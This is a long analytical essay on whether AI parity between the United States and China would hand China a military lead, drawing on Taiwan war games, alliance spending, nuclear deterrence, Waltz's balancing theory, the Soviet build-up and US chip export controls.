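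AI may also make Chinese command more centralised. If software lets a headquarters in Beijing watch every ship, its leaders will be tempted to direct them all, and local officers will get even less practice at making their own decisions. Such a force could react quickly while its communications worked but very slowly if they failed. For much the same reason, Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack PLA networks in a war, to create uncertainty and set commanders against commissars.

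Still, AI parity could narrow the American advantage in experience without removing it. Good advice helps people most when they would otherwise decide badly, so equally good decision-support software might add more to the PLA than to US forces, whose officers have more practice. The effect would be largest in work that officers can rehearse on a computer, such as moving supplies or planning a missile attack, and smallest when a surprise is new to both the officer and the software.

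## Geography, allies and nuclear weapons

Amodei did not say which "military-strategic advantages" he had in mind. The most obvious is distance, because China would fight a war over Taiwan from its own coast while the United States would have to cross an ocean. China could also choose when to start the war and concentrate on it while American forces had commitments elsewhere. Its shorter-range nuclear weapons might be another advantage. These advantages all apply in Asia, but the passage, which 404 Media quotes in full, ends with China leading "on the global stage".

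### What distance costs the United States

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The nearest large American air base, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is about 640 kilometres from Taipei. Guam is about 2,750 kilometres away and Hawaii more than 8,000.

Distance limits how many missions aircraft and warships can carry out, and although AI can plan their journeys better, it cannot shorten them. Suppose a fighter cruises at 850 kilometres an hour, spends an hour over Taiwan and needs four hours on the ground between flights. It could in principle make 3.7 flights a day from Okinawa but only 2.1 from Guam, and the flights from Guam would need tanker aircraft to refuel it on the way. Warships must return to port to reload their missiles, and Hawaii is nine days from Taiwan at 20 knots.

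Mark Cancian of CSIS told The New York Sun (*As Many as 10,000 Yanks Could Perish in Battle of Taiwan*) that China has many more airfields near Taiwan than the United States does. It also has enough accurate missiles to cover most American bases in the region until it runs out of them.

In the earlier model of military build-ups, distance has the same effect as a lower conversion efficiency, but only in some places. China's military spending in 2025 was about 35 per cent of American spending. If each dollar bought both countries the same strength, China could match the United States near Taiwan by bringing all its forces, provided the Americans could bring no more than 35 per cent of theirs. In practice China would also hold some forces back, but a far smaller share of its forces is on the other side of the world.

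### Public war games

In a war game, people play the opposing sides, and rules determine the results of their decisions. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe the best-documented public game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in *The First Battle of the Next War*. They set it in 2026, played it 24 times and based the rules on past battles and published data about weapons. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games stopped after about three weeks of simulated war.

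In the scenario judged most likely, Taiwan resists and the United States joins at once. Japan lets American forces use their bases there, and its own forces fight only after China attacks Japanese territory. The scenario also assumes that Chinese pilots are as good as American ones and that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile designed for targets on land, has some ability to hit ships.

The table gives the results, with average losses where the scenario had several games.

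| Scenario | Outcome | American losses | Chinese losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely assumptions | China loses two games; the third is a stalemate leaning against it | 270 aircraft, 17 ships | 155 aircraft, 138 ships |
| Assumptions that favour China | No clear Chinese success; mostly stalemates | 484 aircraft, 14 ships | 327 aircraft, 113 ships |
| Assumptions that favour the United States | China loses both games | 200 aircraft, 8 ships | 18 aircraft, 129 ships |
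| Taiwan fights alone | China takes Taipei after 10 weeks | none | 240 aircraft, 34 ships |
| Japan stays neutral and China keeps American bombers away | China wins | 4 carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers, 15 submarines | two-thirds of its landing fleet |

Geography hurt both sides in these games. The United States and its partners had few bases near Taiwan and crowded their aircraft onto them, and Chinese missiles caused about 90 per cent of their aircraft losses by hitting planes on the ground. Being close to Taiwan makes it easier for China to bombard the island than to occupy it, because an occupation requires carrying an army across open water. In the most likely scenario, China lost 90 per cent of its large landing ships, and the 30,000 soldiers left ashore held about 7 per cent of the island and depended on supplies from the air.

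China also failed to take Taiwan in a war game run by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, Taipei Times (2023) reported. The fighting ended after two weeks, and China lost 156 warships. Taiwan, Japan and the United States fought together in that game too.

China could blockade Taiwan instead of landing troops. CSIS's *Lights Out?* concludes from 26 war games that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China, because it could easily grow into a large war. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that most teams escalated, though reluctantly. In the most violent games, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China often lost more.

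The Pentagon's secret war games seem to go worse for the United States than games run by outsiders. Analysts and organisers have said that China often wins the secret games, according to The Washington Times (2023), and Hegseth has said "we lose every time". Taipei Times reports his remark alongside a classified assessment, the Overmatch brief, which describes weak points in American supply chains and China's ability to destroy American forces. The Pentagon has better data than outsiders do, but it may also design some games to expose weaknesses. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these contributes to the difference.

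The public war games are more useful for finding out which conditions matter than for predicting a winner. In every game run by Cancian and colleagues, the United States fired its whole stock of about 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within a week. In the most likely scenario, it then relied on the JASSM-ER. The war with Iran has since used up many JASSMs, so that scenario now looks optimistic, at least until new missiles replace them.

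### Whether the games tested AI

Cancian and colleagues varied about 25 assumptions, none of them about AI. They also limited the players to weapons and techniques that already worked. Two of their variations still give some idea of what AI parity might do.

In one, they weakened both fleets' missile defences, raising the share of anti-ship missiles that hit their targets from between 5 and 8 per cent to 25 per cent. The change was the same for both sides, but it hurt China much more because China had far more ships within range. Equal technology can therefore change who wins. AI that helped both countries' missiles get through would probably favour Taiwan's defenders, while AI that helped both countries' ships shoot missiles down would favour China.

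In the other variation, American pilots and fighters were better than Chinese ones. This had little effect, because the two sides fought few air battles and most American aircraft never got off the ground. An American lead in AI-flown fighters, or the loss of that lead, might matter just as little in such a war. The lead would matter more if the fighters could fly from roads or small islands that Chinese missiles did not cover.

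Other war games involve AI more directly but don't isolate its effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* describes a game in which the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, compared two future US air forces. The players unanimously preferred the one with more drone wingmen, but it also had more bombers and a new fighter. ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress responded to AI-driven attacks on American ports and railways. RAND's exercises about AI as capable as humans provide evidence about how officials might react, but not about who would win. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected an advantage for whoever got such AI first wanted a more aggressive response.

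A better test would be to run the same war game with an American lead in AI, with parity and with a Chinese lead, changing nothing else. Until someone does this, these games don't support the claim that AI parity would decide a war over Taiwan.

### From a regional advantage to a global lead

The PLA is most dangerous near China. Jones and colleagues describe a particularly serious threat inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. They say the threat increasingly extends to the second island chain, which includes Guam. Farther away, the PLA has few bases and limited transport by air and sea, so it would struggle to keep a large force supplied.

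The United States keeps about 55,000 military personnel in Japan and 36,000 in Germany, according to 2022 figures that Cancian and colleagues cite. It has 11 large aircraft carriers and can refuel and repair its ships in friendly ports on several oceans. China has one acknowledged naval base abroad, in Djibouti. With its carriers and access to foreign ports, the United States could stop tankers bound for China thousands of kilometres from the Chinese coast. China imports most of its oil, although stockpiles, pipelines from Russia and electric cars would reduce the effect of losing these shipments.

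Submarines are the best American answer to Chinese missiles because they can operate inside the area that surface ships have to avoid. In the invasion games they got into the strait and sank many Chinese ships, but there were too few of them. The PLA is weak at hunting submarines, which makes them more valuable. Jones and colleagues recommend adding cheap uncrewed underwater vehicles that could lay mines, gather intelligence and attack ships. These would need good AI, since radio barely works under water and nobody can steer them from a distance. They would also have to be manufactured, which China could do too.

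But China's reach is growing. The Pentagon's latest report on China revealed new missile threats to the American homeland, according to Erickson (2026, *Quoted in Washington Times Article*). Such missiles could damage bases and ports far from Taiwan but could not hold territory or protect Chinese trade.

A regional victory might also have global effects. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. If a Chinese conquest or blockade cut them off, the United States would lose the main source of its lead in compute. China would suffer too, because Chinese companies get most of their computing power from chips made in the same factories. China would probably not capture the factories in working order. The United States has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, so this danger should shrink if production there grows.

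### How allies change the comparison

The comparison of US and Chinese resources leaves out America's richest allies. SIPRI's estimates for 2024 show how much difference these allies make at market exchange rates.

| Countries on the American side | Countries on the Chinese side | Combined spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | $997 billion to $314 billion | 3.2 |
| United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan | China | $1,150 billion to $314 billion | 3.7 |
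| All of NATO and the same four partners | China | $1,659 billion to $314 billion | 5.3 |
| All of NATO and the same four partners | China and Russia | $1,659 billion to $463 billion | 3.6 |

China has partners too, so the last row includes Russia on its side. This almost eliminates the advantage from adding every American ally. Russia might not fight for China, but it could tie down European forces just by threatening to attack.

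Allies add more to American industry than these ratios show. South Korea and Japan build about two-fifths of the world's merchant ships by tonnage. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that every producer of advanced chips needs. But American law bars the navy from building warships abroad unless the president makes an exception, and yards in South Korea and Japan are within range of Chinese missiles.

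A much larger economy does not guarantee dominance, as Lind's history shows. Allied economies are also harder to turn into a combined military force, because allies buy different equipment, keep forces at home and have to agree on what to do. In the most likely invasion scenario, only Taiwan, Japan and Australia helped the United States. Together they account for about a sixth of the allied spending in the table's third row.

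Even Japan's help is uncertain. Its treaty with the United States commits each country to act if either is attacked in territory that Japan administers, which does not include Taiwan. The Japan specialist Jeffrey Hornung, quoted by Cancian and colleagues, writes that none of the decisions about Japanese help are "legally automatic" and that the prime minister makes them. In November 2025, the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Such a threat is the legal condition for Japan to use force when it has not itself been attacked. Her statement makes help more likely, but a later prime minister could decide differently.

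The American position depends on several governments making the right decision in quick succession. If, to use invented numbers, there is a 90 per cent chance that Taiwan resists, an 80 per cent chance that the United States then fights, and an 85 per cent chance that Japan then opens its bases, the chance of all three is only 61 per cent. China has to make only one decision, which may be a greater strategic advantage than anything in its arsenal. AI parity would neither create nor remove that advantage.

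### Nuclear arsenals and retaliation

Either country could still defend itself with nuclear weapons if it lost a conventional war. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. It may have deployed up to 34 of them and keeps the rest in storage. The United States and Russia each have 3,700 to 4,400 warheads in their military stockpiles and more than 1,700 deployed, according to The News.

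China is quickly expanding its nuclear arsenal and already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia, though not enough warheads to match. Defence Industry Europe reports that China's stockpile may pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, still only about a quarter the size of the American or Russian one. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and no treaty has ever limited China's.

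Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. A country has second-strike capability if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. When both sides have it, starting a nuclear war is suicidal. According to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), this arrangement played a central part in preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

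A disarming attack is very hard because it must destroy every launcher. Suppose an attacker faces 200 launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, it destroys all of them only 13 per cent of the time, and on average two survive. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time, which leaves nearly one chance in five of nuclear retaliation. In reality, the results would not be fully independent. A breakthrough in detection might expose every launcher at once, but a single flaw in the attacker's software might also leave dozens intact.

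Destroying the other side's nuclear forces would be harder for China than for the United States. The United States has 400 intercontinental missiles in silos, and planners usually assign two warheads to each silo to be confident of destroying it. That would take 800 warheads, more than China has. China would also have to sink every American missile submarine at sea, each of which can carry about 90 warheads.

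### Ways AI might weaken a second strike

In a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed whether advanced AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Lalwani said one way an attacker could do this is to destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike". The other two ways are to disable its command system and to stop its missiles in flight.

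AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones that human analysts would miss. But the attacker has to track each boat until a weapon reaches it. A submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of 45,000 square kilometres, larger than Taiwan, 12 hours after it is detected. The defender can also use AI to design quieter boats, broadcast false sounds and find the enemy's sensors. China's newest submarine-launched missiles have a longer range than its older ones, so its boats can stay closer to home, where Chinese forces can protect them.

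Militaries hide truck-mounted launchers in tunnels or under netting and move them between sites. AI could search satellite images for them far faster than people can. A missile from another continent takes half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 25 kilometres, though roads limit where it can go. Constant surveillance would let an attacker follow the truck, which is the best reason to think that launchers on land are more vulnerable than submarines. The defender could respond by using decoys, digging more tunnels and attacking the satellites. It could also put misleading patterns into the images the attacker collects in peacetime, so that the attacker's software learned to recognise the wrong things.

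Silos cannot move, but a government can launch the missiles in them before enemy missiles arrive. China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is developing an early-warning system, which Kristensen and Korda see as a way to strengthen its second strike. A false alarm could trigger a launch, since leaders would have only minutes to decide.

AI could improve missile defence, which does not require finding weapons before they are launched, by helping to tell warheads from decoys and direct several interceptors at once. But if ten warheads survived a first strike and the defence stopped each with a probability of 90 per cent, it would stop all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Decoys and extra warheads are also cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. A government also could not be sure that its defence would work as well in war as in tests. Cancian and colleagues note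 that tests before the Vietnam War suggested one American air-to-air missile would hit 71 per cent of the time, but its success rate in the war was 9 per cent.

An attack on command systems might stop leaders from ordering retaliation even if all their weapons survived. AI that finds software flaws makes such an attack more plausible. Governments can respond by keeping nuclear networks separate from others, maintaining several independent ways to send an order, and giving submarine commanders sealed instructions to open if their government is destroyed. They can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software before an attacker finds them. An attacker could not fully rehearse such an attack without risking discovery, and the attack would fail if even one backup still worked.

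### The dispute over AI and deterrence

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now, but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Defenders may take many years to build new submarines or tunnels, while an attacker might improve its detection software in months. Past failures to make submarines easy to detect are also a poor guide to the future if AI greatly speeds up research.

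The reply in the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* is that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI's effect on deterrence matters more than its effect on economies or conventional forces. They also warn that AI could encourage arms races and riskier nuclear postures even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two, arguing that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out such a strike but could not be certain enough of success to justify trying.

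Both of the more worried arguments depend on one country having much better AI, which AI parity rules out at the start. Equally capable systems would help one side search for submarines and the other hide them. China could still gain a lead in this field if it put far more compute and engineers into detecting submarines than the United States put into concealing them. But it would start from a weak position in submarine hunting, and American planners could respond to any test they noticed.

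A government's fear of losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may be more dangerous than the loss itself. Horowitz (2026) argues that governments confident in this ability are less likely to integrate AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, so it has more reason to worry about losing the ability to retaliate. Kristensen and Korda write that the main uses of AI in nuclear forces are currently thought to be maintenance, training and monitoring.

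### How much conventional superiority could achieve

If China did gain a large conventional advantage while both countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, nuclear threats would add little to that advantage, according to War on the Rocks. A threat to destroy a country that can destroy you in return is hard to believe, because carrying it out would make no sense. For the same reason, the United States might struggle to deter an invasion of Taiwan with nuclear weapons, since it would be risking its own cities for an island it has no treaty to defend.

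Nuclear weapons seem to protect a country's survival much better than its distant interests. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in occupied territory in 1973. The United States has been far stronger than North Korea for decades but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO countries sent Ukraine arms but did not send their armies to fight a nuclear power, although their combined military budget was much larger than Russia's.

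China might also have an advantage in a nuclear war confined to Asia. The Heritage Foundation (2026) simulated one and found that China's shorter-range weapons, and a system that sends warheads partly around the Earth in orbit, could let it escalate in ways the United States had no good response to. The United States is building a new nuclear cruise missile for its ships that would fill part of this gap. The simulation used AI as a tool and did not compare the two countries' AI. Heritage has long argued for a larger American arsenal, and its finding that such a war could stay limited depends on how leaders would behave after the first nuclear explosion, which there is no experience to judge by.

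With conventional superiority, China might therefore take Taiwan, push American forces out of nearby waters and make Japan or the Philippines more careful about opposing it. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on an American promise to defend it, which would be harder to believe after such a defeat. China would still be unable to invade the United States or force it to accept terms that threatened its survival.

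Amodei's lead "for everything" would require more than armed force. A country with far better AI could win markets and allies without threatening anyone, and nuclear weapons could not prevent that. But CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that even the only country with human-level AI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost. Under parity, China would have to do this against a rival with equally good AI and the ability to destroy its cities.

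## Whether a military imbalance would grow or be corrected

Amodei described what China could do with equal AI, but not how the United States would react. States can balance against a rival's growing power by building up their own (internal balancing) or by working with allies (external balancing). If the United States balanced quickly enough, a larger Chinese military effort would make the rivalry more expensive for both countries without giving China a lasting lead.

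### Waltz's argument for balancing

The best-known reasons to expect balancing come from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. His *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) starts from what he calls anarchy, meaning that no authority above states protects them. Each state therefore has to provide for its own security, and power is a means to that end. A state with too little power may invite an attack, and one with too much may lead others to arm and combine against it.

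Waltz thought two superpowers would balance each other more reliably than several great powers would. Each of several powers can hope that another will deal with a threat. Two superpowers know that they are each other's danger, and each treats the other's gain as its own loss. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could dismiss the crisis over Czechoslovakia as a quarrel among people of whom Britons knew nothing. President Truman could not dismiss the war in Korea that way in 1950, because only the United States could stop a Soviet ally there.

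Waltz also argues that superpowers depend less on allies. The United States could oppose Britain and France when they attacked Egypt in 1956 because they needed American protection far more than it needed theirs. That part of the argument fits the present less well. The United States might be able to match Chinese production alone, but it would still need Japanese bases to use its forces near Taiwan.

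Waltz compares his theory to a theory of markets, which explains the pressures on companies without predicting what any one company will do. Similarly, a state under pressure to balance may do it late or badly. His examples of successful balancing include the coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler, which won only after enormous wars. An imbalance can therefore do great damage before other states correct it.

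### Why an American response might come too late

The United States could probably afford to match a Chinese military build-up. If China doubled its military spending from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent of GDP, it would spend about $670 billion a year at 2025 levels. Even if each of those dollars bought 1.6 times as much as an American one, as the Long Term Strategy Group's estimate for equipment implies, the United States could match China by spending 3.5 per cent of its own GDP. It spent 3.1 per cent in 2025 and about 6 per cent in the mid-1980s.

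The United States might not notice China's shift to military use in time, though. Satellites can photograph a new warship in its dock, but they cannot show what share of China's compute is used for weapons work. The United States could therefore fail to see how strong China has become, even if Waltz was right that a state in a bipolar world can easily tell who its rival is.

Uncertainty can also cause a state to overreact. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own programmes. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Waltz considers overreaction the typical danger of a bipolar world, but a lesser evil than miscalculation, because at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars.

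Domestic politics could delay a response to a threat that everyone can see. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz recalls that the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said his party would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935. Britain might have hesitated partly because it had several possible partners against Germany and hoped they would act, but Baldwin blamed the voters, who could also delay a response in a bipolar world. In the United States, much of the planned spending on missiles and drones depends on a bill that Congress may not pass.

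Even a government that recognises the threat and funds a response may have to wait for its factories to produce the weapons. The United States, for example, receives some missiles three years after Congress pays for them. The earlier model of military build-ups gives a rough estimate of the lead that such a delay allows. Suppose two countries are equally strong, 10 per cent of their strength wears out each year, and one of them doubles its yearly additions. If the second country does the same a year later, the first country's lead peaks at about 10 per cent. If the second country waits three years, the lead reaches about a quarter, and if it waits eight, more than half.

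Once the second country is adding equipment as fast as the first, the lead shrinks even if the second country does nothing more, because the extra equipment that the first country bought early also wears out. A 25 per cent lead falls to between 8 and 9 per cent within seven years. In this model, a late response makes the lead larger and longer-lasting but not permanent. The danger is that China would use a temporary lead, for example to take Taiwan. The United States has some time to respond because it starts with the larger stock of weapons.

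### Whether a lead in AI would compound

In the model, military strength does not help a country produce more strength. That assumption might be false for AI. If AI improves AI, and better AI speeds up weapons research, the country that is ahead may also gain strength faster. Its rival could then match its spending every year and still fall further behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a military imbalance would grow with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Billions of automated researchers might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates that American technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The two sides had roughly similar numbers of troops and tanks, but the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers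 and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

If a century of progress took ten years, each month of lead would equal ten months of progress at the old pace. The present American lead of six and a half months in models would then equal about five and a half years of military technology, if the armed forces could adopt new technology that fast. Matching the technological lead in the Gulf War would require a lead of two to three years. That comparison probably overstates the effect of technology, because Iraqi crews were poorly trained and fought in open desert against an enemy that controlled the air.

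The argument doesn't apply directly to two countries with equal AI. If they have equally good models and the same compute for improving them, both improve at the same rate and neither pulls ahead. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy similarly writes that the gap in capabilities is what counts, and that China is unlikely to lose its position as a great power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's.

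Amodei's conclusion would follow from parity only if the advantage from greater military effort compounded. That advantage might shrink instead, because compute used for weapons research can't also be used to improve AI. Suppose two countries start with equal AI and the same fixed amount of compute. Country A uses 40 per cent of its compute for weapons research and 60 per cent for improving AI, while the split in country B is 10 and 90 per cent. If the rate at which AI improves is proportional to the compute used to improve it, and the productivity of B's AI doubles every year, A's doubles every 18 months.

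At first, A does four times as much weapons research as B. After six years B does as much weapons research per year as A, and between the seventh and eighth year it overtakes A in total weapons research since the start. A, which concentrated on weapons, has a large lead for several years and then loses it because its AI has fallen behind.

This result depends on A having to use its own resources to advance in AI. If A could steal B's models or train its own to imitate them, it would get much of the benefit of B's research and could keep using its compute for weapons. Amodei's claim is therefore most convincing if China can follow the American frontier with few resources and put what it saves into its armed forces. Protecting American models from theft would then matter for the military balance even if it did not prevent AI parity.

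### The Soviet build-up

The Soviet Union had a smaller economy than the United States and put a much larger share of it to military use, as Amodei thinks China could do. To match a rival that spends 5 per cent of its output on defence, an economy 44 per cent as large has to spend more than 11 per cent. In 1976 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union was spending 11 to 13 per cent, and its estimates for the 1980s were 15 to 17 per cent. These figures are uncertain because the Soviet government kept its real military spending secret and set most prices itself.

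The CIA had earlier put the Soviet share at only 6 to 8 per cent. It doubled its estimate because it learned that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than it had assumed, not because it had found twice as many of them. The Soviet Union was getting about half as much from each rouble as the CIA had thought. Outsiders can therefore count a rival's weapons fairly well and still be badly wrong about the resources needed to make them. They might make the same mistake about China, with estimates that are too high or too low.

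The large Soviet military share did shift the balance. The United States had many times more nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but within about ten years the Soviet Union had reached rough parity in long-range nuclear forces. In Europe, the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks than NATO. The United States responded slowly. It was fighting in Vietnam for much of that time, and afterwards let its military share fall to about 5 per cent. This part of the record supports Amodei, because a determined rival with less than half of America's output caught up while the United States watched closely.

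The Soviet Union did not gain a commanding lead. From the late 1970s the United States invested in stealth aircraft, precise weapons and better sensors instead of matching Soviet numbers, and in the 1980s it also raised military spending to about 6 per cent of GDP. Some of the resulting weapons helped defeat Iraq, whose army used largely Soviet equipment. AI parity could make a similar response to China much harder. Without better AI to offset China's numbers, the United States would have to produce more weapons itself, rely more on allies, or find an advantage in some other technology.

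Soviet economic growth fell from more than 5 per cent a year in the 1950s to about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. The arms industry must have contributed to the slowdown by taking many of the best engineers and machines from civilian factories. Economists disagree about how much, because central planning also wasted resources in the rest of the economy. The Soviet Union still kept up the competition for more than two decades before its economy gave way, which shows that a rival can remain dangerous for a long time while exhausting itself.

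China could keep up a military competition with the United States at much lower cost than the Soviet Union did. Its economy is larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was, so it could match American military spending with 4.8 per cent of its output, less than half the Soviet share. Its arms makers can also draw on an efficient civilian industry, which the isolated Soviet arms industry could not. However, China's government has kept its military share low for years and has shown no sign yet that it intends to copy the Soviet Union.

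The two economies also depend on each other in ways that the American and Soviet economies did not. Waltz thought that the superpowers' economic independence gave them fewer occasions for dispute. The United States can interrupt China's build-up by withholding AI chips, and China can interrupt the American one by withholding rare-earth magnets. Each can therefore slow its rival without fighting, but each also has a reason to act early, before the rival finds another supplier.

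### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less secure. The second state responds, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Waltz points out that this can happen even if both states want only safety.

Amodei argues that Americans should act on what China could do, which could feed such a cycle. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. American companies have many times more compute than Chinese ones, the United States spends nearly twice as large a share of its output on its armed forces, and its leading AI developers work for the Pentagon. The official might conclude that China needs a larger military share to avoid falling behind. Americans would then see the increase as proof that Amodei was right.

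Qi (2026), who teaches international relations at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that China and the United States both treat AI as central to modernising their armed forces. Officials on both sides say they do not want an arms race, but neither country is willing to appear weak. When one deploys something new, the other feels pressure to catch up and commits at least as many resources. Qi warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

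Qi thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. If he is right, better communication would help only up to a point, because each side would learn that some of its fears about the other were justified.

Qi expects the dangers to grow as AI moves from single weapons to command. A faster drone has limited effects, but software that connects sensors and weapons across a region could turn an isolated incident into a larger fight before commanders understood what had happened. At the nuclear level, the weaker side might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to fire first. He argues that keeping a human in charge of the launch order would not remove that danger, because AI would also shape the information that reaches the human.

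Qi's comparison of the two countries' restraint is less convincing. He calls China's approach more explicitly regulatory, but the Chinese documents he cites are an initiative and a position paper addressed to all countries. His American example is a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. On this evidence, the United States has the more definite rule, though the Pentagon can change it at any time.

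### Export controls

Export controls are meant to prevent AI parity. Amodei, quoted by 404 Media, calls well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". In its 2026 paper, Anthropic asks the government to tighten the controls, disrupt Chinese distillation of American models and speed up the use of AI in democracies.

American policy on AI chip sales to China has changed direction several times. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the United States first imposed broad limits in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. About a year ago President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not Nvidia's best.

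In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of certain advanced chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review instead. It caps a product's shipments to China at half of what the maker sells for use in the United States, and bars sales to military users. The bar on military users probably achieves little, because the PLA can download models that Chinese companies have trained on the chips.

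By May 2026 the government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters. Many may never arrive. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

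The 19 November rule on renting computing power was a sharp turn towards stricter controls. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

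The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. But it drops a Biden-era export-control category for model weights (the files that contain a trained AI), which the government never enforced.

Smuggling has weakened all of these rules. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The gap comes from servers shipped through third countries, because China records where goods were made and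 Taiwan records where it first sent them. The trade figures also cover ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 suggest that many contain AI chips.

Congress may tighten the rules further with the Chip Security Act, which would require sellers to verify where advanced chips are and report any that are diverted. Congress might add it to the annual defence bill in December, according to Reuters. Nvidia already offers software that can locate its chips but opposes making it compulsory.

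Export controls help only if compute limits Chinese AI and a lead of a few months or years matters a lot. Jeffrey Ding disputes the second point in ChinAI. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, he argues, China has time to develop its own advanced chips and build supply chains that later controls cannot reach. The controls would then have slowed China only in the early years, before AI mattered much to national power. If powerful AI changes the balance within two or three years, as Amodei expects, China's own chips and supply chains would come too late to outweigh the benefit of the controls.

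China's small orders for the H200 fit Ding's worry that it will learn to do without American chips. They don't show that the controls pushed China in this direction, since it already wanted its own chip industry before 2022. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, the controls could still work for some time.

Controls could also hurt the American build-up. China threatened countermeasures in November, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. American arms makers need some of these materials for products such as thermal cameras. A dispute over chips could therefore slow production of drones and missiles, where the United States is already weakest.

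### A matching build-up

The United States could instead accept parity in AI and put more of its own resources into its military. This would work only if it noticed Chinese gains early, paid for a response and could build the weapons in time. To stop an invasion of Taiwan, it would need enough missiles, mines and submarines to sink the landing fleet, and shelters to protect its aircraft on the ground, but it would not need as many ships as China.

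The choice of weapons also affects the security dilemma. Waltz argues that war becomes less likely when weapons make defence easier and attack harder. Sea mines and shelters threaten China much less than bombers that can reach its cities.

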